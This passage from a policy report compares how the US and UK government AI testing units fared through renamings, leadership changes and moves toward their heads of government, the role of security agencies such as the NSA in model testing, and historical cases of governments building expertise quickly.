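Because the arrangement is informal, the center still formally belongs to NIST and Raman is still its acting director. Its officials may have two sets of superiors, and nobody outside can tell whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. The arrangement also depends on who holds which job. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, that Clayton would run Cairncross's old office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head. Clayton was already the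 director of national intelligence and, since October, the coordinator of the government's AI policy. One of the center's two White House supervisors had changed within six weeks of the plan becoming public.

### London under three prime ministers

When Labour came to power in July 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute lost its main backer, Rishi Sunak. Keir Starmer's ministers kept the institute and left its name unchanged for seven months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

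He narrowed the remit at the same time. The institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although harm to society had been one of the taskforce's main subjects in 2023. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

The institute's work narrowed less than its remit did, and "security" was broad enough to cover most of what its researchers were already doing. After the renaming, the institute published its large study of how AI persuades people, which is partly a question about society. It also kept studying loss of human control, the main subject of its letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026.

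The London institute's technical team roughly tripled between May 2024 and August 2025, mostly under Labour, although the Conservatives had founded the institute. London also changed directors. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete later took over. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, two of the senior technical leaders, stayed throughout. De Zoete, who now runs the institute under a Labour government, advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023. In Washington, by contrast, a director's previous employer was apparently enough to disqualify them.

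Burnham, who took over in July 2026, moved the institute closer to his own office and promised it more money. The US also moved its testers closer to the head of government that year. The British government announced its move, and four months later the institute could still publish its directors' warning to the prime minister. In the US, the administration paused the center's reports, and then the center's officials moved closer at the request of people who have not publicly explained the arrangement. Being close to the head of government is probably good for a testing unit if it can still publish bad news.

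The British institute had several advantages in July 2024. Most British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, and Labour had promised binding rules for the biggest AI companies, so its ministers did not object to the institute's purpose. The institute had also been testing unreleased models for at least five months. The American institute had published its first test results only two months before Trump's inauguration, so it had much less to show a sceptical new administration. Any of these differences could explain why the British institute had an easier transition, but two cases are too few to separate their effects. The British institute also hasn't yet faced a government that disliked it, so its record under three prime ministers is weak evidence of how it would cope with one.

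### What moved and what stayed

| Change | Name | Remit | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | same | lost its main source | same | no known change |
| Kelly leaves, February 2025 | same | same | director lost | new agreement with Scale |
| US renaming, June 2025 | new | foreign models and foreign rules added, content authentication dropped | head of AI safety stayed | testing continued |
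| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | same | Chinese propaganda added | more recruitment by March 2026 | tests of Chinese models |
| Burns loses the post, April 2026 | same | same | researcher replaced by science manager | three new testing agreements in May |
| Fall resigns, July 2026 | same | same | acting head | Kimi K3 tested with the UK |
| "Super intelligence", autumn 2026 | new | same, with "SI" for "AI" | no known change | guidance and chemistry test published |
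| White House reporting, autumn 2026 | same | same on paper | three officials due to move | unclear |
| UK renaming, February 2025 | new | bias dropped, crime added | technical leaders stayed | testing continued and the team grew |

The three renamings did little visible harm to testing. The US center's worst setbacks came in the sixteen months between its two renamings, when it lost two directors and had to pause its public reports. There was more reason to worry about the center in June 2026 than in June 2025, although the official announcements suggested the opposite.

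MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the first renaming as a continuation of the core mission under a new name and credited support from both parties. That view has held up fairly well. Within a year the administration was signing agreements with three more developers, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach. One of the three was Elon Musk's xAI. According to Fortune, Musk's companies had not joined OpenAI, Google and others in signing up to help the institute with its guidelines in early 2024.

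The emphasis on security probably made it easier for xAI to sign and for Republicans to back the center's bill in committee. It is hard to say how much easier, because Anthropic had just publicly shown a model that could find unknown software flaws, and that would have frightened officials whatever the center was called.

Defenders of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The gain in prominence is plausible. The center's test results had little effect on the June 2026 decision about Anthropic's models, and an official who works near the people making such a decision is more likely to be heard.

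Part of the center's funding is temporary, though. Transformer reports that the center has about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it didn't come out of NIST's other AI work. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of its funding even if nobody decides to cut it.

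Critics saw the first renaming as a change of purpose. Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. He was partly right, since the new tasks on foreign regulation and competition fit his description, but the tests for dangerous capabilities continued. His point about accountability looks stronger now than in July 2025, when the center was still publishing its model reports.

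Independence is the more serious worry. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wants nonpartisan experts to do this work for the public's benefit. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did, because they can't see the reports on American models.

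Institutional memory is harder to measure. A director learns which company engineers return calls and which promises were left out of the written agreement, and a successor has to learn this again. By July 2026, four people, counting Burns, had led the center in under two and a half years. People outside the center have also forgotten some of its history. Johnson, a specialist reporter, dates its testing work with OpenAI and Anthropic to early in the Trump administration, but that work began under Biden. The mistake is easy to make because the center has changed its name and its department has removed some of its web pages.

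On balance, the center's defenders were right about its ability to test models, at least until the summer of 2026, but its freedom to report its findings was fragile, as critics had said.

### Telling a new label from a lost capacity

An outsider should look first at the people who run the tests, because replacing an experienced tester takes about six months, while a minister can replace a director in an afternoon. Christiano's staying is therefore better evidence of the center's condition than Fall's leaving. Losing several senior testers within a few weeks would be a much worse sign than another renaming. The three officials bound for the White House are a borderline case that depends on whether they keep supervising tests from there.

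Developers' safety reports are useful evidence of a government testing unit's capacity because the unit doesn't write them. If a company credits the unit with finding particular flaws, the unit had both access and skill. By this measure, the US center looked weaker than the UK institute in 2026. One missing credit means little, but a unit that disappears from several companies' reports has probably lost access, skill or both.

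Comparing each published test with the one before also helps, because a unit may drop a subject, shorten its agent runs or stop describing its methods without announcing it. For example, Khanna's office could spot the missing propaganda results because the earlier reports were public. What a unit publishes about companies in its own country is a good indicator of its independence. Repeated reports on foreign models show that the staff are competent, but any government would be happy to publish those.

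Job adverts are weaker evidence, but better than a mission statement, because a unit that is hiring engineers has some money and expects to have work for them. Farewell messages and ministers' speeches are very weak evidence. Kelly called the institute's future bright two weeks before its staff were expecting dismissal, and Lutnick announced a break with the past, but most of the testing stayed in place.

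All of these signs come late. Staff can run an old set of tests for months after the people who wrote it have left, and the results will look normal until new models become too capable for the questions. A test published today may also reflect decisions made long before, as DualChem did. Usually the earliest warning is that a unit stops producing new kinds of test, and an outsider may need a year to be sure this has happened.

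## Using intelligence and defence agencies instead

A government that can't wait for a new unit to hire staff could give the testing to an agency that is already staffed. Intelligence and defence agencies have people with security clearances, computers approved for secret material, large budgets and, usually, the support of whichever party is in power. Tens of thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors work at the Maryland compound that houses the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The article calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models.

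That goes too far. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the headcount at the compound is as poor a guide to AI testing as the British science ministry's 1,500 civil servants were in 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, also acknowledges some gaps. It tells agencies to buy AI faster in order to close "the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. It also asks for a plan to give every security agency enough computing power, including new high-security facilities if Congress pays for them. These agencies start well ahead of a new institute in clearances and buildings, but perhaps not in knowledge of frontier AI.

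### The main units

| Body | Start | Main task | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA AI Security Center | September 2023 | protecting AI systems, test methods | – |
| Energy Department | 2024 (tests of Anthropic's models) | nuclear risk | ten national laboratories in TRAINS |
| TRAINS taskforce | November 2024 | joint national-security tests | more than ten agencies by May 2026 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2016 | cyber defence, including for AI | – |
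| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | November 2024 | research on AI and cyber threats | £8.22 million at first |
| Pentagon AI office | 2022 | military use of AI | – |

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, 34 days before the Biden administration announced the civilian institute. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) describes the center as the planned focal point for evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The Record reported that Nakasone placed it inside the agency's existing Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and wanted it to draw on foreign intelligence and help companies protect their intellectual property. Protecting a model from spies takes different skills from testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, though the two jobs overlap in cybersecurity.

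The Energy Department's laboratories design American nuclear weapons, so they are the obvious place to judge whether a chatbot can provide dangerous information about them. The department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that separated worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The company could hardly have built the filter alone, because most of its staff are not allowed to see the information needed to recognise a worrying nuclear question.

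The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce gave the civilian institute a way to use such knowledge without becoming part of a defence or intelligence agency. The institute announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy (2024). That December, PNNL (2024) reported that it was one of ten national laboratories that had joined. MeriTalk reported that the subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

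*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in 2026 TRAINS was still under the US center and was going to assess companies' models before release. By May it included more than ten agencies, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone*, which relied on NIST for the count. Membership is a weak measure of capacity because an agency can join by sending one person to meetings. Little is public about what the taskforce has tested.

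Britain has mostly brought security officials into its civilian institute instead of moving testing to the security agencies. GCHQ's director sat on the original taskforce's advisory board, and a former GCHQ official later ran the institute for a time. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their systems. The Laboratory for AI Security Research works with universities and companies to study AI and cyber threats. Neither has taken over the institute's testing of frontier models before release.

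The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office joined TRAINS at the start, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Its main job is to help the armed forces use AI. The autumn 2026 switch to "super intelligence" applies to its name. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their products on classified military networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In principle, cleared staff could use those networks to ask a model questions involving classified information, which they could not enter into a commercial service.

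### Who may test what

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of frontier models by subject and by whether the tests were classified. The civilian institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and systems that act on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk. Other agencies would develop classified tests in their own fields, which would also be voluntary for companies.

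NIST (2024) announced TRAINS 27 days later as a way to carry out the memorandum. Around the same time, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether Trump would keep the memorandum, and noted that national security policy tends to change less between administrations than other policy does. This was partly right. Biden's memorandum outlasted his executive order on AI by 501 days, but Trump then rescinded the memorandum in one sentence of NSPM-11.

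Trump did not publicly replace Biden's division of labour. He did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Secretary, and it mentions neither NIST nor the US center. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA's AI Security Center and several departments had the same deadline to arrange voluntary partnerships with companies, which could include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. A classified annex, due in September, may assign more tasks. Most of the public text concerns the government's own use of AI rather than how criminals might misuse companies' future models.

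The executive order of 2 June 2026 covers companies' models, but only their cyber abilities. The NSA shares the classified test with two other agencies but has more say than they do, because its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same order, the White House ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

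The US center had already tested unreleased models under Trump before the order, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The center's mandate still comes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 instructions, which give it the lead only on unclassified tests. The Energy Department and TRAINS no longer have a presidential memorandum behind their testing. They may well have continued, since an agency needs no memorandum to examine a model with the developer's consent, but their formal position since June is unclear.

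Observers disagreed about the direction of the June directives. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious, custodial approach in both. EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties while speeding up deployment. Klare's reading fits the executive order, but the memorandum's first stated aim is faster adoption, which supports EPIC's reading. The NSA has to serve both caution and faster adoption, and may end up testing the same models it has been ordered to adopt.

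### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to solve without a secret key. Someone who finds a faster method may be able to read messages or forge signatures. The NSA has worked for decades to find such methods in foreign systems and to prevent others from finding them in American ones. Cryptography is therefore about the most favourable test of in-house expertise for any security agency.

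VandeHei says the episode began in the summer of 2026 with private discussions between the Trump administration and the AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US center that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. All three did, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The sources said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had held back since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

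On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Some operators already faced a 1 January deadline, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not at first reconcile this with the "significant threat" in the NSA's own notice.

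The two can be reconciled. The longer extract in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) shows that the NSA was describing the discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers, and warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A danger can be serious for secrets that must be kept for twenty years without putting bank accounts at risk this week. But few readers of a short notice would work this out, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

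Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not threaten NIST's post-quantum standards, and they promised to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

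The companies did not mention a pause, though they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like an indirect objection to one. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The NSA may want more than a pause. According to the Reuters sources, it has shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

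The episode gives mixed evidence on how much expertise helps. The NSA could turn a difficult mathematical finding into instructions for thousands of organisations, while a civilian testing unit of 30 people would probably have had to look for cryptographers first. But as far as anyone outside knows, the discoveries came from the companies, and the agency heard about them because the companies chose to report them. Despite its decades of expertise, the NSA depended on developers to learn what unreleased models could do, just as the civilian testers did.

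### Speed, pay and scope

Security agencies can probably start a new kind of test sooner than a new institute can, because they already have staff. The White House announced its evaluation framework in August 2026, about two months after ordering it, while the UK institute took up to 287 days to reach its first pre-deployment test. This comparison overstates the security agencies' advantage, because the NSA's AI Security Center was already 32 months old in June, and the two months measure the time to announce a framework rather than to complete a test. Security agencies also grow slowly after they start, because new staff have to wait for clearances.

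Using intelligence and defence agencies doesn't solve the pay problem either. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use their existing special hiring and pay powers, and asked officials to start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, which could save time if the government vets them in advance. None of this brings a federal salary close to a $1 million company package. The NSA has an advantage in hiring mathematicians who want to break codes because they have few other employers to choose from, but machine-learning engineers have many.

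The agencies' narrow focus is a bigger weakness. The classified test under the June order covers hacking ability, and the subjects listed for TRAINS are mostly weapons and infrastructure. In NSPM-11, officials defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but the research they asked for was for the government's own missions. The UK institute's letter to Burnham, by contrast, was mainly about companies using AI to build better AI. An agency whose staff think mainly about foreign adversaries might be slow to look for a danger that starts inside an American company.

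Foreign cooperation can work very well among a few close allies. British cyber officials publicly confirmed the undisclosed cryptographic discovery by 3 December, one day after the American notice, and added that there was "no immediate threat". Countries outside the closest intelligence alliances would find it harder to get such access. The draft NSA rules could also deny access to individuals. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and one of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work. The UK institute, by contrast, considers applicants of any nationality for at least some posts.

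Companies seem willing to tell the NSA things they would not publish. The agency keeps secrets well and can warn them about foreign spies. But security agencies belong to a government that also buys AI. In NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly depart from his policies on military and intelligence AI. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, may therefore hesitate to give the Pentagon's testers an unfinished model.

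### Findings that nobody outside can check

VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, partly through NSA reviews that the public knew little about. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. If he is right, the government has in practice been doing something close to the licensing that the June order disclaims. A company that loses months of sales because of a mistaken test may not be able to see the evidence, and rival researchers can't repeat the test to find the mistake. The agency could also mistakenly pass a dangerous model, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice.

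The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a standards agency lacks. It breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit when a flaw that should be repaired is not. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017 and attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If the NSA had the right to see AI-made discoveries first, it would have to decide whether to disclose or keep secret many more flaws.

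In December 2026 the agency warned the public, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It deserves credit for this, because every organisation that adopts stronger encryption becomes harder for the NSA to read. But two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so officials could not have expected the secret to last. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead it was meant to protect in this one subject.

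There is a convincing case for secret testing in nuclear weapons and in parts of biology and cyber operations. Some tests need classified knowledge, and publishing the marking scheme for a question on weapon design would do more harm than the model being tested. This case does not cover most of what the civilian units test, such as whether safeguards resist a known trick or whether an agent goes beyond its instructions.

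Agencies can usually disclose that they have tested a model, even when the questions must stay secret. Anthropic published an accuracy figure for its nuclear filter without revealing what the filter looks for. The NSA could publish which models it has examined, for how long and with what overall result, unless naming a model would expose a weakness. Biden's division of labour was sensible because it limited secret testing to the subjects that needed it and left the rest to a body that could publish.

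Someone with clearance but no stake in the result should still check the secret part of the work. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees are the obvious choice because they already oversee the NSA. To do it properly, they would need technical staff who understand frontier models, and they would have to recruit them from the same small pool of people as everyone else.

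## Earlier cases of states building expertise in a hurry

In June 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a one-page plan for a committee of scientists to work on new weapons. About seven months later, a laboratory the committee had set up was testing radar from a university roof. Eighty years on, British ministers took more than four years from promising a new research agency to launching its first programme. The UK institute took about nine months to reach its first pre-deployment tests and the US center took about twelve, much closer to the wartime pace.

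The table compares six earlier bodies. It measures time from when a government proposed or approved each body or, for Bletchley Park, from when war forced it to expand.

| Body | Start | First useful result | Time | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wartime research office | June 1940 | radar on test, January 1941 | 7 months | 1,500 at its peak, plus nearly 4,000 in its radar laboratory |
| Bletchley Park | September 1939 | first wartime Enigma messages read, January 1940 | 4 months | 8,955 in January 1945 |
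| NASA | April 1958 | first launch, October 1958 | 6 months | about 8,000 at opening |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | first vaccine deal, July 2020 | 3 months | 202 in December 2020 |
| UK research agency ARIA | November 2019 | first programme, early 2024 | over 4 years | 8 programme directors in September 2023 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | October 1972 | first report, July 1974 | 21 months | about 140 in 1995 |

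### Radar

The plan came from Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed a research institution in Washington and feared that the United States would enter the war with outdated weapons. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that his committee started with eight members and no other staff. But it had money from the president's discretionary budget, so it did not have to wait for Congress.

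At its first meeting the committee decided to pay universities and companies to do the research instead of hiring researchers itself. It surveyed the country's university laboratories that summer and favoured those that needed the fewest new people and least new equipment. It could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, and contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing a contract. Within a year it had started more than 200 contracts. In June 1941 Roosevelt made it part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Congress funded. OSRD eventually spent over $536 million.

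Its largest project was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which opened on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists. They were testing radar on the roof by January. They had a large head start because a British delegation had just given the Americans the cavity magnetron, the component that made the new kind of radar possible. The laboratory designed almost half of the radar used in the war, according to MIT News.

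The Radiation Laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. Its former director, DuBridge, called it a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, and it had no permanent place in either the government or the university. Most of the staff returned to academic life. But many of the first employees of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence laboratory that MIT opened in the early 1950s, came from the Radiation Laboratory, according to Lincoln's own history. OSRD also shut down after the war, and other agencies divided up its subjects. The expertise survived mainly in people whom the government no longer employed but could find again.

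### Codebreaking

Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, was founded in 1919 and had 168 staff in 1939. Its head, Alastair Denniston, began recruiting from universities before the war. A colleague quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park* remembered him dining at Oxford and Cambridge colleges and coming home with promises from academics to attend a training course. When war broke out, he already had a list of willing people who knew roughly what the work involved. Building the list took only some dinners and a short course. It resembles the reserve of vetted AI experts that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed.

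Britain's codebreaking agency had largely given up on the German military's Enigma cipher machines by 1939. Polish codebreakers, who had read Enigma messages earlier in the decade, shared their methods that summer, and the agency, by then at Bletchley Park, read its first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021) dates the arrival of the first "bombe", a machine for finding Enigma settings, to May 1940. The agency had a budget of £100,000 to develop it, although senior staff had fought over whether it would work.

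After that, the agency grew more slowly than popular accounts suggest. By late summer 1941 it still had only about six bombes, and its sections quarrelled over who could use them. Four leading codebreakers bypassed Denniston and complained directly to Winston Churchill that they were short of staff. Denniston lost his post in February 1942.

By January 1945 the agency employed 8,955 people, including 5,599 from the armed forces. Most of the staff were not codebreakers. Running a bombe for 24 hours took ten operators, so 200 bombes needed about 2,000 people, mainly women from the navy. Total headcount is therefore a poor measure of the agency's expertise, as it is for the AI institutes.

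Officials hid the spending in the budgets of several ministries, so the nearly £12 million that Smith could trace is only a fraction of the true cost. After the war, the agency asked for about 1,000 permanent posts, six times its 1939 staff. It still exists today as GCHQ.

### NASA's inheritance

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower sent Congress a bill for a civilian space agency on 2 April 1958 and signed it 118 days later. Bills on the US center have been before Congress, in various forms, for more than two and a half years.

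NASA opened on 1 October 1958 and launched a space probe ten days later because the Air Force had already started the project. NASA also inherited most of its staff. It took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research agency founded in 1915, with about 8,000 employees and several large laboratories. Vannevar Bush had once chaired that committee, and the historian Daniel Kevles has argued that it gave him a model for the National Defense Research Committee in 1940.

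NASA's first human spaceflight, in May 1961, is a fairer measure of its own pace. It came 31 months after the agency opened. By then NASA had absorbed the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun. Congress raised its budget roughly tenfold between 1960 and 1965, and its staff reached about 36,000. Of the six cases, NASA had the fastest legislation and is one of the longest-lived, since it is still the main American space agency.

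### The Vaccine Taskforce

British ministers said in April 2023 that they were modelling their AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had set up that taskforce in April 2020 to get the country a Covid-19 vaccine. In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to chair it for six months and report directly to him. Its first deal, with Pfizer and BioNTech, followed in July, according to the end-of-year report by the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020). Vaccinations began on 8 December.

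The Taskforce had 201.7 full-time-equivalent staff that month, 79.9 of them from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Industry advisers suggested people they knew, and consultancies lent staff with experience in health. By December, 38 people in the Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest. The government evidently decided that managing those conflicts would be easier than doing without the expertise.

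Bingham's team recommended deals, and a small panel of ministers decided on the largest ones. The business department cut its own approval time from four weeks to seven to nine days, while still requiring a full business case. In September the Treasury raised the limit on what the department could spend on one investment without its approval from £70 million to £150 million. The first contract, with AstraZeneca, dates from August, so the higher limit can't explain the Taskforce's early speed. Ministers' readiness to decide quickly probably mattered more.

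The government also accepted a great deal of risk. It agreed to pay £914 million up front in five contracts before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and the payments in two of them were non-refundable. Spending saved much less time when something had to be built. The government spent £93 million to bring forward the opening of a vaccine manufacturing centre by a year, but by August 2020 it expected to gain only two or three months.

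British vaccine science predated the Taskforce. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* credits the Taskforce, but also the country's existing research infrastructure and pre-pandemic networks of experts.

The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* explains that in October 2022 the government moved vaccine buying to the UK Health Security Agency as a permanent function and gave the work on domestic manufacturing to a different office. A month later, Bingham accused ministers of "dismantling" the country's defences against future pandemics (Woodcock 2022, *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*). The UK Health Security Agency (2025) told the Covid inquiry that it now held the Taskforce's expertise. Both could be partly right, because an agency can take over contracts and procedures but not people who have gone back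 to their companies. Bingham herself had left after six months.

### A slow start and a quick end

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, shows how long the same country can take without an emergency. The Conservatives promised an agency for high-risk research in November 2019, and the government set aside £800 million for it in March 2020. Parliament passed a special act for the agency in February 2022. The act exempted ARIA from the usual public purchasing rules and from freedom of information requests, and stopped ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

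The first person chosen as ARIA's chief executive withdrew before starting. His replacement, Ilan Gur, arrived that summer, and the agency was legally established in January 2023. It named eight programme directors in September and opened its first programme, on cheaper computing hardware for AI, early in 2024. Waiting for the law took about half of the four years, and finding a leader, hiring from scratch and letting the directors choose their subjects took the rest. ARIA had less reason to hurry because it is meant to support research that may take a decade to produce results, but a government that builds a testing unit in the same order will face the same kind of delay.

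The Office of Technology Assessment took 21 months to produce its first report, and dismantling it later took about half as long. Congress created the office in October 1972 to advise members on the effects of new technology. Its staff worked with outside contractors and panels of experts, and it was overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. By 1995 it had about 140 staff and a budget of some $22 million, and had produced around 750 reports.

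Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own spending. They stopped funding the office, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the act that created it, so the office has existed in law for 31 years without any employees. Congress's audit agency did not set up a sizeable technology assessment team until 2019.

The office had a legal basis, a bipartisan board and two decades of published work, but its opponents were still able to close it by leaving its funding out of a spending bill. This suggests that a statute alone may not protect the US center.

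### What the fast cases had in common

| Condition | Fast cases | UK institute at its start | US center at its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed emergency | war, Sputnik, pandemic | no, but an urgent prime minister | no |
| Available experts | many | some, for much lower pay | some, for much lower pay |
| Existing core | agencies, laboratories or companies | one researcher | NIST's measurement staff |
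| Purchasing freedom | usually | priority within ordinary rules | no |
| Leader with direct access to the top | usually | yes | no |

The emergency was the main cause of the other conditions. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD's research already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. Many felt that the work was urgent, and more so once their friends and relatives were fighting. OSRD also handled deferments from military service for its researchers, so some young physicists had to choose between the radar laboratory and the Army. AI researchers, by contrast, can earn much more outside government.

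Mobilising experts, even willing ones, takes them away from other work. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists disruption to the rest of research as one of the four main trade-offs in a crisis. The AI institutes have disrupted very little because they have hired so few people.

The most consistent feature of the fast cases is an existing core to build on. Bletchley had a working agency, NASA had 8,000 people, the radar scientists had the magnetron, and the Vaccine Taskforce could buy from companies that were already developing vaccines. Britain's AI taskforce had one researcher, so reaching a first pre-deployment test in nine months was a better performance than it appears, though Hogarth's outside partners supplied part of the missing core.

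Purchasing freedom seems to matter less by itself, though it helps a body that already knows what it wants to buy. ARIA had more purchasing freedom in law than the Vaccine Taskforce did, but was years slower.

The case for a single accountable leader is also weaker than its supporters tend to assume. Bush, who had direct access to Roosevelt, fits the description well. But at the Vaccine Taskforce, Bingham set the strategy while a civil servant answered for performance, and officials settled the details of the civil servant's role only in November 2020, when most of the deals were done. Denniston had little influence in Whitehall, according to the museum at Bletchley Park, yet he recruited the people who made the early breakthroughs. His agency needed someone at the top of government who would listen, and the four codebreakers reached that person by bypassing their own chief. The UK institute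 had this kind of access under Sunak and has it again under Burnham, whereas the US center's first director worked inside NIST, two levels below a cabinet secretary.

### Building a weapon and testing a product

In 1945 Bush himself warned that "we must proceed with caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime". He was writing about peacetime science in general, and he disliked the idea of officials directing it.

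Later critics have focused on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb and is cited by politicians far more often than OSRD. Mowery, Nelson and Martin argued in 2010 that it was a poor guide to climate policy, because it had one goal and one customer, while new energy technology has to suit millions of private buyers. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, accept much of this but think OSRD as a whole, with its dozens of programmes, is a better model for some modern problems.

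In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. The following March Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against one, saying that rivals would notice such a project and try to sabotage it. Both were discussing how to build powerful AI, so the comparison is weaker for a unit whose job is to test it.

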